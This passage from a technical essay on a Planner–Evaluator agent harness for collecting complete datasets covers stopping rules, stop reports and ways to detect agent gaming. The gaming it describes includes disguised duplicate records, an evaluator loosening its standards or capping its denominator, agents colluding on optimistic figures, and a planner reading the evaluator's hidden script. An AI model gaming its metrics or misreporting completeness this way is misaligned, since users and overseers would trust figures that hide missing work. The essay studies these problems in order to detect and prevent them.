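where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring η, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.69, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.06. Li and colleagues chose this formula because the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to find.

ECHO trains the critic along with the policy because a frozen critic becomes outdated. Early in training, the policy makes crude mistakes that general hints can fix, but later its mistakes are more subtle. Across four kinds of task, including web shopping and multi-step search, a small model averaged 77.85 with ECHO, compared with 70.57 with standard reinforcement learning. On search alone, it scored 47.25, compared with 33.25. Forage can't use this method directly because it requires a reward model that can score every attempt, and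 nobody has one for a collection of unknown size.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Forage. It keeps the model weights, the task and the rule for selecting an output fixed, but changes the instructions and procedures that an Actor uses to do the task and an Evaluator uses to gather evidence about the result. In one example, the Actor has to prepare a budget workbook. The Evaluator at first checks only the labels and headers, but an updated procedure makes it read the expense and revenue cells and recalculate the totals.

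The old and new versions of an Evaluator procedure inspect the same outputs, and a reviewer with fixed instructions compares their reports twice, in opposite orders. The new version replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers it both times. A new Actor procedure has to produce a fresh output that wins its own comparisons, so it gets no credit when the Evaluator selects an older output.

This method completed 37.0% of the 600 office tasks in AutomationBench, compared with 35.4% when the Evaluator's procedures stayed fixed. On 97 banking tasks, it completed 49.5%, compared with 47.1%. These gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they are only modest evidence for letting the Evaluator's procedures change. Removing the Evaluator's ability to inspect results with tools lowered the scores more, to 34.3% and 46.0%. A comparison system that could see the benchmarks'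 own scores did much better than the agents did with their own checks, reaching 42.6% and 56.4%.

Forage gives its Evaluator more freedom than Verify by Doing does, because the Evaluator can also change what counts as an item. V2 doesn't review these changes. A harness could do so by running the old and new measuring scripts on the same dataset and asking a separate session, with fixed instructions, to examine the records that the two scripts treat differently.

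The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) recommends holding a standard steady while an agent works towards it and raising it only afterwards, as a teacher would with a student. In a data collection, the Evaluator therefore shouldn't change the contract and stop in the same round, because the Planner needs at least one round to work under the new rules.

### Rules for stopping

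Language models often misjudge when they have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of user documentation, cites an experiment in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5% of attempts. It also cites evidence that models may rely on superficial signs, such as how many turns they have taken.

In V2, the Evaluator decides when to stop. It considers the metrics and judges whether the denominator has settled, whether there are other places to look, and whether more work is likely to achieve much. The 90% coverage target is only a guide. The table shows an invented run on the ministry's archive. The archive holds 1,600 notices, but the agents don't know this.

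| Round | Estimated total | Valid records | New records | Coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 400 | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 900 | 500 | 72.0% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 1,250 | 1,190 | 290 | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 1,250 | 1,240 | 50 | 99.2% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,240 | 0 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 1,600 | 1,450 | 210 | 90.6% | 90.6% |

After round four, the collection looks finished. Then the Evaluator follows up a notice cited in a court ruling and finds the merged ministry's old website, which has 350 scans. The Planner's first script can't read them, but its second script reads 210 of them.

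A coverage target alone would have stopped this run after round three, with a quarter of the archive missing. A target still helps prevent a stop when the known gaps are large. The user should set it before the run and apply it to the low end of the coverage range.

A stable denominator is better evidence, but only if it stays stable long enough. For a possible later version, Xie suggests stopping when the estimate has been stable for two rounds. If the Opus runs on graphics cards had stopped the first time an estimate repeated, runs 002 and 005 would have ended in round two with estimates of 285 and 255 cards. Those estimates later rose to 303 and 273. Waiting for the same estimate three times in a row would have prevented both mistakes. None of the six runs met that condition in its four rounds, so each would have needed at least one more round, costing about $1.26.

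An estimate can also stay the same because the Evaluator hasn't looked anywhere new, as in rounds two to four of the ministry run. A round should therefore count towards stability only if the Evaluator tried a kind of source it hadn't used before.

The number of new finds per round shows whether the current method still works. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that ends a search after several consecutive steps fall below a usefulness threshold. But a Planner that reaches the end of the news page will also stop finding anything new. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) handles this better. When an agent stops finding new documents but hasn't covered every part of the question, the controller prompts the agent to change direction before stopping becomes an option. The estimators of unseen items described earlier can also estimate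 how many remain in the places the agents have searched.

Few new records may also mean that the agent isn't opening what it finds. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 questions that each described one scientific paper. With keyword searches, the right paper appeared in the results for 476 of them. In 277 cases, the agent never opened that paper and gave a wrong answer. In 167 of those cases, the run had reached a limit on turns or on the amount of text. The Planner should list promising unopened results so that the Evaluator can tell whether a source has no new records left or still has results to read.

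Requiring an agent to open more results may not be enough to improve its accuracy. Li and Zhao also tried a rule that made the agent inspect a paper before it searched again. The agent made 27.4% more inspection calls, but it tried to inspect the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191, and its accuracy stayed at 24.6%.

The cost of another round should also affect the decision. The agents should continue if

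expected new items × value of one item > cost of the round.

After round four of the ministry run, the Evaluator estimates that ten notices are missing. If another round costs $1.26 and finds five of them, each costs about 25 cents, not counting the time someone spends checking them. That may be too much for a rough survey of government publishing, but it is very little for a lawyer who needs every notice on a subject. This calculation undervalues rounds that improve the estimate. Round five finds no new records, but it is the most useful round after the first three because it shows that 350 notices are missing.

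The last rule is a hard budget, which prevents endless work but provides no evidence of completeness. One Sonnet run without earlier lessons used all eight rounds and ended with 92.9% coverage. The harness should record that such a run hit its limit, so that nobody thinks the Evaluator decided to stop it.

These rules need to work together. The agent instructions in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) allow an agent to stop when any one of several conditions is true, such as when more searching would bring very little benefit. That may suit a written report, which can be useful without every source. Meeting one condition is enough to stop work on a collection, but not to call it complete.

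| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The Planner is still finding many new records | Continue |
| Few new records, but unopened results or unsearched places remain | Send the Planner there |
| High coverage, but the estimate or the contract has just changed | Work at least one more round under the new version |
| Low coverage and no new records | Check the measuring script, then try another kind of source |
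| Coverage above the target, a stable estimate, and nothing new from a new kind of source | Stop and report the collection as complete under the contract |
| No budget left, or another round costs more than it is worth | Stop and report the collection as incomplete |

The harness can force a search of a new kind of source by refusing the Evaluator's first request to stop. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar outside program. In one run, the program rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it hadn't tested. The agent still kept its original baseline, so the extra searching didn't lead it to invent an improvement.

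### Two runs that stopped below 100%

Six of Forage's Sonnet runs on graphics cards started with lessons from Opus. Five of them reached 99.7 to 100% coverage, while run 005 stopped at 92.5%. Its denominator was 266, so it had about 246 cards. The Evaluator also calculated a worst case of 89.1%, which would fit 246 cards out of 276, and stopped because it decided that 89.1% was close enough to the 90% target.

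A firm target for the worst case would have made the Planner continue. The run had at least one round left, because none of the six runs used more than seven rounds. Rounds in this group cost about $1.14 on average, so if another round had found half of the 20 missing cards, each card would have cost about 11 cents. The lessons from earlier runs also suggested that the Planner could fill more gaps. The Evaluator stopped too early, unless the user had little use for the missing cards.

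The other run worked on a research-level mathematics question about solving a large system of equations efficiently. Its Evaluator checked the solution on seven points with a script that searched the text for keywords. The solution scored 83.2%, and the Evaluator stopped after two rounds because it concluded that the remaining gap came from the script. A mathematician can write the same operation as a symbol, as a typesetting command or as "Kronecker product", so a correct passage may not contain the expected keyword. The Evaluator recorded that scores from this kind of check tend to stall at 80 to 85% even for good solutions.

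Xie considers this a better decision than pursuing 100% on a faulty test. Stopping the Planner was reasonable, because it could only have raised the score by adding keywords. But the Evaluator had six rounds left to write a better test. In later runs, Evaluators added checks that ran the solution's code, and those runs scored 98.7 to 100%. The first solution may have been just as good, but its run ended without a measurement that could show this. Xie didn't compare any of the solutions with a known answer.

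The same problem could affect the ministry's archive if the measuring script fails to match titles with unusual punctuation. To check, the Evaluator should take ten notices from its list of missing items and search the dataset for each one by hand. If it finds eight of them, the script needs fixing, but if it finds none, the Planner still needs to plan how to collect the missing notices.

### Stopping early and padding the answer

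*DeepSearchQA* tests whether agents can find a complete list without adding wrong items. It has 900 questions in 17 fields. One asks for every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the reference answer, and the benchmark's makers removed questions that proved ambiguous.

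The agent isn't told how many answers to find. An AI judge compares the agent's list with the reference, and the results fall into four groups. The table shows the share of results in each group for the two best systems in the original tests, published in January 2026.

| System | Exactly right | Some answers missing | All answers plus wrong ones | Nothing right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
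| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |

Both systems sometimes stopped too early and sometimes padded their answers, adding doubtful items in case some were right. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet with the data it needed but stopped when it couldn't open the file. Gemini had the same problem but looked for other sources and got part of the answer. If asked which US states border Maine, an agent that pads might list both New Hampshire and Vermont, although only New Hampshire does.

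Padding a collection with guesses can raise recall while making the collection worse. Suppose a question has 20 answers and an agent has found 15 with no mistakes, for an F1 of 86%. It then adds ten guesses, of which three are right. Recall rises from 75% to 90%, but precision falls from 100% to 72%, and F1 falls to 80%. A Forage pair that measures only coverage would detect the rise in recall but miss the drops in precision and F1, so the metrics file should report precision as well.

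The benchmark paper describes stopping as one of the main abilities tested, but the benchmark scores only the final list. A missing answer may mean that the agent stopped too soon, searched in the wrong place or found the answer and rejected it. In one case that the paper classifies as a stopping failure, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship, an error that more searching wouldn't have fixed.

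Scores have risen since then. In an August 2026 test by OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5 led with 77.0% accuracy with up to 25 search turns. In the original tests, which used a different set-up, Claude 4.5 Opus got 24.0% of the lists exactly right. LLM Stats, a site that collects published benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 in June, which is probably an F1 score rather than a share of perfect lists.

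### What the stop report should contain

An incomplete collection can still be useful if its readers know what is missing. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether AI systems report such gaps. The benchmark has 72 tasks about company purchases, compliance audits and security incidents. The system can read only the documents its permissions allow, and in 58 tasks it can't see something it needs for a complete answer.

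In one task, the system has to advise whether a company purchase should go ahead. The documents it can read support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should block the deal. Another document mentions that restricted material exists, so the correct response is to withhold a recommendation and report the missing annex.

Tallam's main measure is the unsafe completeness rate:

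incomplete tasks with a complete-looking answer and no correct gap report / all incomplete tasks.

A simple program that always answered from the visible documents and never mentioned a gap had a rate of 100% by design. Claude Haiku failed on six of the 21 incomplete company purchase tasks (28.6%), and GPT-4o failed on one. Both had a rate of zero on the compliance audits.

The models were worse at describing what was missing. A perfect gap report scores 1, and the best model, Claude Opus, averaged 0.74 to 0.79 on the three kinds of task. Tallam's gap reports list the missing material, the part of the system that holds it, and the claims that depend on it, because a vague warning that some data may be missing doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular result.

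These tasks are easier than a real collection in one respect, because the documents reveal that something is missing. The Evaluator can't report the scans if it never finds the old website. A stop report should therefore also list where the agents looked, so that a reader who knows the ministry can notice what they overlooked. After round six, the report for the ministry's archive might look like this:

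| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Stopped, incomplete |
| Reason | The Planner can't read the remaining scans, and another round with the same tools is unlikely to help. |
| Definition | Contract version 1, notices dated 30 June 2026 or earlier |
| Valid records | 1,450 |
| Estimated total | 1,600, with a range of 1,590 to 1,640. The old website's index lists 350 of these as scans. |
| Coverage | 90.6%, with a range of 88 to 91% |
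| Recent changes | The estimate rose from 1,250 to 1,600 in round five. The last three rounds added 50, 0 and 210 records. |
| Places searched | Current website, older index, the merged ministry's old website, newspapers, court rulings |
| Places not searched | Paper archives, the national library's copies of old websites |
| Known gaps | 140 unreadable scans, and about ten notices that the older index lists but whose pages don't load |
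| Affected claims | Yearly totals for the merged ministry, and any claim that it never issued a notice on a subject |
| Reasons to reopen | A tool that can read the scans, an official count above 1,640, or a notice from a place not listed here |

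## Detect gaming by the planner, the evaluator or both

All the figures in a stop report come from the agents, and coverage can rise even when the Planner collects no new notices. In the smaller archive, the Planner has collected 240 of an estimated 300 notices.

| What happens | Records counted | Denominator | Coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest count, correct estimate | 240 | 300 | 80% | 80% |
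| The Planner adds 36 disguised duplicates | 276 | 300 | 92% | 80% |
| The Evaluator drops 50 uncollected notices from the definition | 240 | 250 | 96% | 80% of what the user asked for |
| Both agents miss the same 100 notices | 240 | 300 | 80% | 60% |

When both agents miss the same 100 notices, the metrics are identical to those of the honest count. The problems can also combine. If the Evaluator has dropped 50 notices and both agents have missed another 100, ten duplicates are enough to bring the reported count to 250 out of 250. Reported coverage is then 100%, although the Planner has only 60% of the archive.

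### Deliberate gaming, flawed measures and honest mistakes

The 36 duplicates could have got into the dataset in several ways. The Planner might be gaming the measure deliberately, by changing the titles of notices it knows are copies so that the measuring script counts them again. It might instead be optimising towards a flawed measure, adding PDF versions of web pages because coverage rises each time, without checking whether they are new notices. Or both agents might share an honest error, believing that the PDF and the web page are different notices.

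The dataset could look the same in all of these cases. Evidence of the cause is more likely in the collecting script and the Planner's log. For example, code that shifts a notice's date by one day is hard to explain innocently. Method isolation prevents the Evaluator from reading those files, so a person or a separate program has to inspect them after the run. Even then, a language model's written reasoning may leave out why it did something.

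If the agents misunderstood PDFs, a clearer identity rule solves the problem, but if the Planner disguised copies on purpose, all of its other records need checking too. The coverage figure is wrong either way, so it makes sense to correct it before investigating intent.

Flawed measures are common even when nobody has a reason to cheat. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI systems wrote evaluation code for 20 other agents. Four baseline systems used keyword matching, which scores an answer by counting words from a fixed list, for 35 to 75% of the agents. A system with dedicated evaluation skills used it for 20%. A measuring script that accepts any page containing the word "notice" would similarly count some of the ministry's job adverts.

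### Partners or incentives

Xie doesn't expect either agent to cheat. V2 treats them as partners, and isolation protects "the independence of their judgment, not their intent". The main danger in this view is anchoring, which means stopping at the first source or number an agent sees.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a system that hides information from its agents for a similar reason. The system tests AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. A planner chooses which weaknesses to probe but never sees the meeting transcript, so that striking details don't narrow its strategy. The evaluator sees the transcript, the question and the answer, but nothing about the planner's strategy.

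One of Xie's examples goes beyond anchoring, though, because it involves a response to an incentive. A Planner that sees the criteria may "optimize for passing checks rather than doing thorough work".

The opposing view is that incentives matter whatever the agents intend. The best evidence for it is in *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), which improves two sets of written instructions, called skills, without retraining the model that uses them. One skill tells a solver how to answer open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice. The other tells a rubric writer how to produce scoring criteria for each question. If the solver's average score rises, the score alone can't show whether the answers improved or the criteria became easier, and a rise in coverage is ambiguous in the same way.

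Chen, Song and colleagues tested a version that used the solver's score to decide whether to accept changes to the rubric writer's skill. On a set of health questions, its internal score was still 89.1 at the end, although its score under the benchmark's official criteria had peaked and then fallen. Across three models and five benchmarks, this version did worse than a solver with a fixed rubric writer in 13 of 15 cases, and worse than the unoptimised model in seven.

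The criteria also got worse. With GPT-4o on the health benchmark, they covered 32.1% of the official criteria, compared with 37.8% for the fixed rubric writer. The acceptance rule could cause this without any intent to cheat, by favouring criteria that the solver already met.

Forage doesn't select its Evaluators by their coverage figures, but the Evaluator has a 90% target and decides when to stop, which gives it an incentive to make the collection look finished. V2's six Opus runs on graphics cards suggest that this incentive is weak. After the first round, the Evaluators changed their estimates of the total 12 times, and 11 of those changes raised it, which lowers coverage. An Evaluator acting on the incentive would more likely have lowered the total.

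But five of the six runs also ended on exactly 100%. This could mean that the Planner filled every gap, or that the Evaluator moved its estimate to match the Planner's count. After the first run's surplus, the Evaluator recorded a lesson named "denominator_should_track_collected_reality", which a later Evaluator could read as an instruction to copy the count. The harness can test for this by saving the estimate before and after the Evaluator sees each new dataset.

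V2's results are compatible with Xie's view of the agents as partners. A design that guards against bad incentives is still safer, because hiding each agent's files from the other can't stop an Evaluator from lowering its own standard.

### When the Planner pads the dataset

The ministry's contract ignores capitals and punctuation when comparing titles, so a disguised duplicate must differ in some other way. It might have a date that is one day off, or be a translation with a different title. Duplicates also arise by accident. In V2, Sonnet runs without earlier lessons collected between 406 and 3,743 raw records each, many of them duplicates, for a task that Opus estimated had about 300 cards at most. An excess of 36 duplicates among 276 rows is much harder to notice than a total of 3,743.

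The Evaluator can detect them by calculating coverage in two ways. The row count gives 276 / 300, or 92%. But the Planner still has only 80 of the 100 notices in the Evaluator's private sample, which gives 80%. Putting the padded count into the Lincoln-Petersen formula also gives 80%:

D = 276 × 100 / 80 = 345, and 276 / 345 = 80%.

The duplicates raise the row count and the new estimate by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The false 92% appears only if the Evaluator keeps the old estimate as the denominator. The metrics file should therefore show coverage of the sample beside coverage by row count. Chance can move the result from a sample of 100 by about eight points either way, so a 12-point difference between the two measures is worth investigating. Six duplicates would add only two points and probably go unnoticed.

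The new total of 345 is still wrong, so someone has to find and remove the duplicates. In this dataset, 72 rows belong to a duplicate pair (36 copies and 36 originals), so ten random rows have about a 95% chance of including at least one of these 72. Comparing the two coverage figures can also reveal invented records and job adverts, since they add rows without adding any notices from the sample.

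In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues describe agents that revise their own skills. In one task, writing reports with no reference answer, the revised skills gamed the scoring rubric. An independent judge caught the gaming, and adding one detector repaired the rubric. A judge that understood the task then preferred the revised system's reports to the original system's in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

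The same approach would suit a collection. If an outside check finds that the Planner has counted translations as new notices, the measuring script needs a test for translations. But fixing one weakness doesn't rule out others, and the 77% measures a judge's preference, which could also be mistaken. The outside check therefore has to continue after the fix.

### When the Evaluator lowers the standard

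Suppose the Evaluator decides that scanned consultations no longer count. It had estimated that there were 50, and the Planner had collected none. Coverage rises from 80% to 96% with no new records. If the harness scores the dataset under both versions of the contract, as it should after any legitimate revision, the 80% appears next to the 96%.

The notices that the new rule removes can also suggest gaming. If the Evaluator dropped 50 notices at random, the Planner would already have about 40 of them, so coverage would stay at 80% (200 / 250). Here the Planner had none of the 50. That is a good reason to ask about the rule, but it doesn't prove gaming, because scans are hard to read and the user may not want them.

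The Evaluator can also raise coverage without changing the contract by matching titles more loosely, reclassifying some missing notices as duplicates, or not looking for new sources. Running the new measuring script on the old dataset reveals looser matching. A skipped search appears only as a gap in the stop report's list of places searched.

DecoEvo protects its rubric writer by using two audits, rather than the solver's average score, to decide whether to accept a change. In the first, an auditor sees the question and the criteria, but no answers or scores, and looks for missing requirements. In the second, the auditor compares two answers with nearly the same score, decides which is better before seeing the criteria, and then explains what the criteria missed. A change must improve the result of at least one audit without making the other noticeably worse.

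This version had the highest average score in all 15 cases and beat the fixed rubric writer by an average of 2.8 to 5.0%, depending on the model. It used about as much computing as the version that rewarded easy criteria, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. When Chen, Song and colleagues applied changes to the rubric writer without verifying them, scores on the health benchmark fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points, more than when they removed either audit.

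A Forage harness could start a separate session that sees the user's request and the new contract but not the dataset or the coverage figure. That session would have a fair chance of noticing that scanned consultations had disappeared. Another session could compare two years of the archive that both show 90% coverage, judge from the records alone which year is in better condition, and look for anything the measuring script missed.

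The harness also needs examples that the Evaluator can't redefine. Zhang and colleagues build their metric from small detectors, each for one kind of fault, and adjust it to agree with ten reference items. When they removed the safeguards around those items, the metric became what they call a "vacuous detector", which no longer measured anything useful.

Ten items are few enough for a person to prepare. A user who knows the ministry could name ten notices from different offices and decades, and the harness could check that they still count under every new contract. If two of the ten are scanned consultations, the check will fail if the Evaluator drops that category.

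Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues at Cambridge, who recommend holding a standard steady while an agent works towards it, also use fixed examples. Their system replaces an evaluator only when a challenger is clearly better on cases with known answers. It then erases the old evaluator's scores, because keeping them would mix two standards. They acknowledge that the evaluation is limited to what these examples can measure. For instance, ten notices from the current website would not protect against gaming on the scans.

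It also helps to change one agent at a time. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternates between revising the agent that does a task and the agent that grades it, because simultaneous changes make it hard to tell which one had an effect. By default, DUET also uses a separate set of labelled cases to choose the best versions and decide when to stop. Forage has no such labels, so its closest equivalent is the reserve that neither agent can see.

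### Xie's four kinds of self-deception

V2 groups several of these problems under the name "agent self-deception".

| Kind | What happens | Xie's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator blindness | The agent treats everything it has found as everything that exists. | V1's lone agent reported 100% coverage with 15.9% recall. |
| Self-serving evaluation | The agent designs a measure that guarantees its own success. | In a V1 experiment, the Planner wrote its own measuring script. |
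| Quality-as-completeness | The agent stops because the checks pass, although the work is incomplete. | In Opus run 003, coverage fell from 100% to 88% when the Evaluator made its script stricter. |
| Knowledge contamination | A shortcut becomes a lesson for later runs. | A Planner ran the Evaluator's hidden script, and later runs inherited what it learned. |

The errors grouped here as "self-deception" have different causes. Denominator blindness can be an honest mistake, while quality-as-completeness comes from trusting an inadequate measure. Self-serving evaluation may be deliberate, but an agent could also write a favourable formula without considering its effect. Knowledge contamination can carry any of these errors into later runs.

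Xie's example of self-serving evaluation is a script that sets

denominator = max(estimate, number collected).

With 240 records and an estimate of 300, the formula gives a denominator of 300 and coverage of 80%. If the Planner then reaches 310 records, the denominator also rises to 310, which hides the surplus by showing coverage as 100% instead of 103%.

Xie reports that coverage in this experiment was at least 100% "by construction", but this formula can't guarantee that. Its maximum is 100%, which it gives only once the number of records reaches the estimate. Dividing by the smaller of the two numbers would guarantee at least 100%, since 240 / 240 is already 100%. The script may have worked differently from Xie's example, or the Planner may also have set its estimate very low. Someone who reads the script can spot either formula in a few minutes.

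V2 also claims that method isolation eliminates denominator blindness and self-serving evaluation by design, which is too strong. In most of the Opus runs on graphics cards, its isolated Evaluators still started with estimates below their final ones. Isolation also doesn't stop an Evaluator from putting the same formula in its own script.

### When both agents agree on a wrong answer

A second agent is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens in search agents that create their own training material. A proposer reads a source document and writes a question and an answer that may be wrong. A solver then searches for the answer, and training rewards it for matching the proposer's answer.

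The solver makes five attempts at each question. The proposer gets the highest reward when exactly one attempt matches the proposer's answer, and no reward when all or none do. This encourages difficult but answerable questions. Nobody outside the system supplies correct answers during training.

Suppose the proposer misreads a date. The solver learns the wrong date, repeats it when a later question uses the same document, and matches the proposer again. The training system treats the match as a success. Chen, Li and colleagues call this co-cheating, but say the term "does not imply intentional coordination".

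GPT-6 Astra checked the agents' saved answers against the source documents and could judge about 86% of the cases. This audit had no effect on the training. The table shows false agreement, the share of judged pairs where the proposer and solver gave the same wrong answer. The two models are versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Experiment | Who checked or scored the answers | 4B model | 9B model |
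|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, round 1 | The ordinary solver | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Full training, round 3 | The ordinary solver | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Full training, round 3 | The ordinary solver, after extra checks by the same model | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Full training, round 3 | A solver trained on other sources | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Full training, round 3 | A solver trained on other sources, after the extra checks | 2.0% | 1.7% |
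| Replay of saved questions | The ordinary solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Replay of saved questions | A separate solver trained on the same sources | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Replay of saved questions | A solver trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Replay of saved questions | A solver trained on other sources | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For the extra checks, the same model answered each question three times with the source document and three times without it. The system kept the question only if the two majority answers agreed. The checks used about 90% more compute but barely reduced false agreement.

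The more effective method, CrossFit, divides the source documents into two groups. A solver trained on one group scores questions from the other, so it can't have learned the proposer's mistakes about the documents behind those questions. This roughly halved false agreement in full training and used less compute than the extra checks.

The replay shows why it worked. Chen, Li and colleagues used the same 3,000 saved questions each time, changing only how they trained the scoring solver. A separate solver trained on the same sources did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Splitting the questions at random helped only a little, because questions about the same document could end up in both halves. Splitting by document almost eliminated false agreement.

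The published figures also show how agreement can exceed accuracy. Agreement equals the solver's correct answers, minus those that failed to match because the proposer was wrong, plus the mistakes they shared. For the larger model in round three of ordinary training, this is

68.9 − 2.5 + 8.8 = 75.2%.

Agreement was 6.3 points higher than the solver's real accuracy. With CrossFit, agreement was 70.9% and accuracy was 71.2%. CrossFit also raised scores on 1,325 outside test questions from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger one.

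The study is limited because its auditor was also a language model and both trained models came from one family. Chen, Li and colleagues note that false agreement can fall simply because a system rejects difficult questions. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, given the higher scores on the outside questions.

### What carries over to a collecting pair

Forage's models don't change during a run, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages or the same growth from round to round. The agents still influence each other through the dataset and the gap reports.

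The finding about separate solvers is the most relevant to Forage, which relies on a second agent with its own session. If the Planner copies a wrong release date from Wikipedia and the Evaluator confirms it on Wikipedia, their agreement is very weak evidence that the date is right. The Evaluator needs a source whose data has a different origin, so a hobbyist's website that copied its table from Wikipedia doesn't qualify.

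For the ministry, the Evaluator could check records from the official website against court rulings, and vice versa. The harness should assign these checks by original source, because two rows copied from the same faulty list are likely to share its errors. It shouldn't divide the whole archive between the agents, though, because their lists would then overlap too little for Lincoln-Petersen to work.

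Chen, Li and colleagues measured wrong answers, but the worst errors in a collection are often missing items. If both agents overlook 100 scans, the omission leaves no wrong records to compare with a source. Collecting more may not expose the gap either. Lin and colleagues point out that generating more outputs under the same checks can preserve the same blind spots.

Xie considers whether the Planner and Evaluator could jointly present too optimistic a picture, and calls this "upward collusion". V2 relies on isolation, external anchors and the Evaluator's self-audit questions to prevent it, and lists inherited lessons as the remaining risk. Shared sources and shared models are also risks.

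All the solvers in *False Frontiers* started from the same model, so using different sources can reduce shared errors without changing the model. DecoEvo also used one model for every role. But errors from a model's original training could affect every copy, and neither project tested whether different models would do better. Using different sources should come first, but it is also reasonable to give the Evaluator a different model if the budget allows.

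AI evaluators may also be too lenient towards AI-written work. In an experiment by Iacob and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The team collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded a new reviewer for rejecting them. The new reviewer also had to perform well on papers with known outcomes, so it couldn't succeed by rejecting everything.

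Nobody has tested whether a Forage Evaluator is equally lenient towards plausible notices that its Planner has invented, but the same precaution would take little effort. The harness can keep every false record that an earlier measuring script accepted, add some unusual but valid records, and require each new script to classify both groups correctly.

### Signs, checks and remedies

| Gaming pattern or error | Visible sign | Check | Remedy |
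|---|---|---|---|
| The Planner adds disguised duplicates | The row count rises, but coverage of the private sample doesn't. | Take a few random rows and search for second copies. | Remove the copies and add the disguise to the script's test cases. |
| The Planner adds invented or irrelevant records | Coverage by row count is well above coverage of the sample. | Open the source addresses. | Reject the records and report precision with coverage. |
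| The Planner collects only the items named in gap reports | Coverage of the named items reaches 100%, but coverage of a new sample stays low. | Draw a new private sample. | Report areas to search instead of titles. |
| The Evaluator narrows the definition | Coverage jumps without new records, and most of the excluded items were uncollected. | Score both versions of the contract and test the user's ten notices. | Ask the user to approve the change. |
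| The Evaluator loosens the measuring script | The new script gives the old dataset a higher score. | Run both scripts on known duplicates, false records and unusual valid records. | Keep the old script unless the new one does better on these cases. |
| The estimate follows the Planner's count | Coverage is exactly 100% and never goes above it. | Read the formula, and compare estimates from before and after the Evaluator saw the dataset. | Estimate again from external anchors and remove any cap. |
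| The Evaluator trusts a weak test | Every check passes, but opened records contain errors. | Try a stricter check on the same dataset. | Improve the script and work another round. |
| Both agents accept the same wrong record | Their evidence comes from one original source. | Look for a source with a different origin. | Correct the record and check others from the same source. |
| Both agents miss the same items | The metrics show nothing unusual. | Compare the places each agent searched, then try one that neither used. | Add the new source, raise the estimate and continue collecting. |

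## Carry lessons between runs without biasing the judgement

V2 keeps lessons from every run in a knowledge base that later runs read. This avoids repeated work, such as finding out again which websites block scripts, but it can also carry a mistake that both agents share into later runs.

### How V2 stores lessons

When a run ends, each agent writes its own lessons. The harness gives the Evaluator an account of its own estimates, coverage figures and discovery summaries, and the Planner an account of its own strategies and results. Each lesson is a short text file with an identifier, a summary and a scope. The scope can be one task, one kind of work such as web scraping, or every task. Xie labels all lessons advisory, so a later agent may ignore them.

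If a later run saves a lesson under an existing identifier, the harness stores the new text as version 2 and keeps the old text. At the start of each run, it copies all the lessons into the shared workspace and adds an index of them to both agents' instructions. Opus's six graphics-card runs produced 54 lessons.

One useful lesson from the first of those runs is that TechPowerUp blocks automated requests, so later runs should use Wikipedia's articles on each series of cards instead. Xie expects that any run without this lesson would waste a round on the site, and a round with Sonnet cost about $1.34 when it had no lessons. The block is easy to check by sending the site a scripted request, but the same file also gives a 95% figure for Wikipedia's coverage, which is not easy to check.

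Xie considers a different lesson the most important one for Sonnet, which is that the Planner should write a list of known products straight into its script instead of parsing Wikipedia's tables. Xie reports that Sonnet passed 97% coverage in the first round with this lesson, after spending three to five rounds parsing tables and fixing errors without it. But Xie describes these lists only as "derived from knowledge", which could mean the stored lessons or the model's own memory. A list written from memory isn't evidence that the products exist, and such records would fail the ministry's contract until the Planner found a source address for each one.

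V2 keeps the agents' methods separate while they write lessons, but then lets both agents read all the lessons. A lesson can still describe a method, although Xie considers isolation intact because the lessons contain no code. After the mathematics run whose script searched for keywords, the Evaluator stored a lesson about the limits of keyword scoring. A Planner that reads it learns that extra keywords may raise its score, without opening any forbidden file.

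### Giving Opus's lessons to Sonnet

To test whether lessons help a weaker model, Xie ran the graphics-card task six times in each of three set-ups.

| | Opus | Sonnet without lessons | Sonnet with Opus's lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Mean rounds | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Mean cost | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |
| Final denominators | 265 to 303 | 320 to 411 | 266 to 359 |

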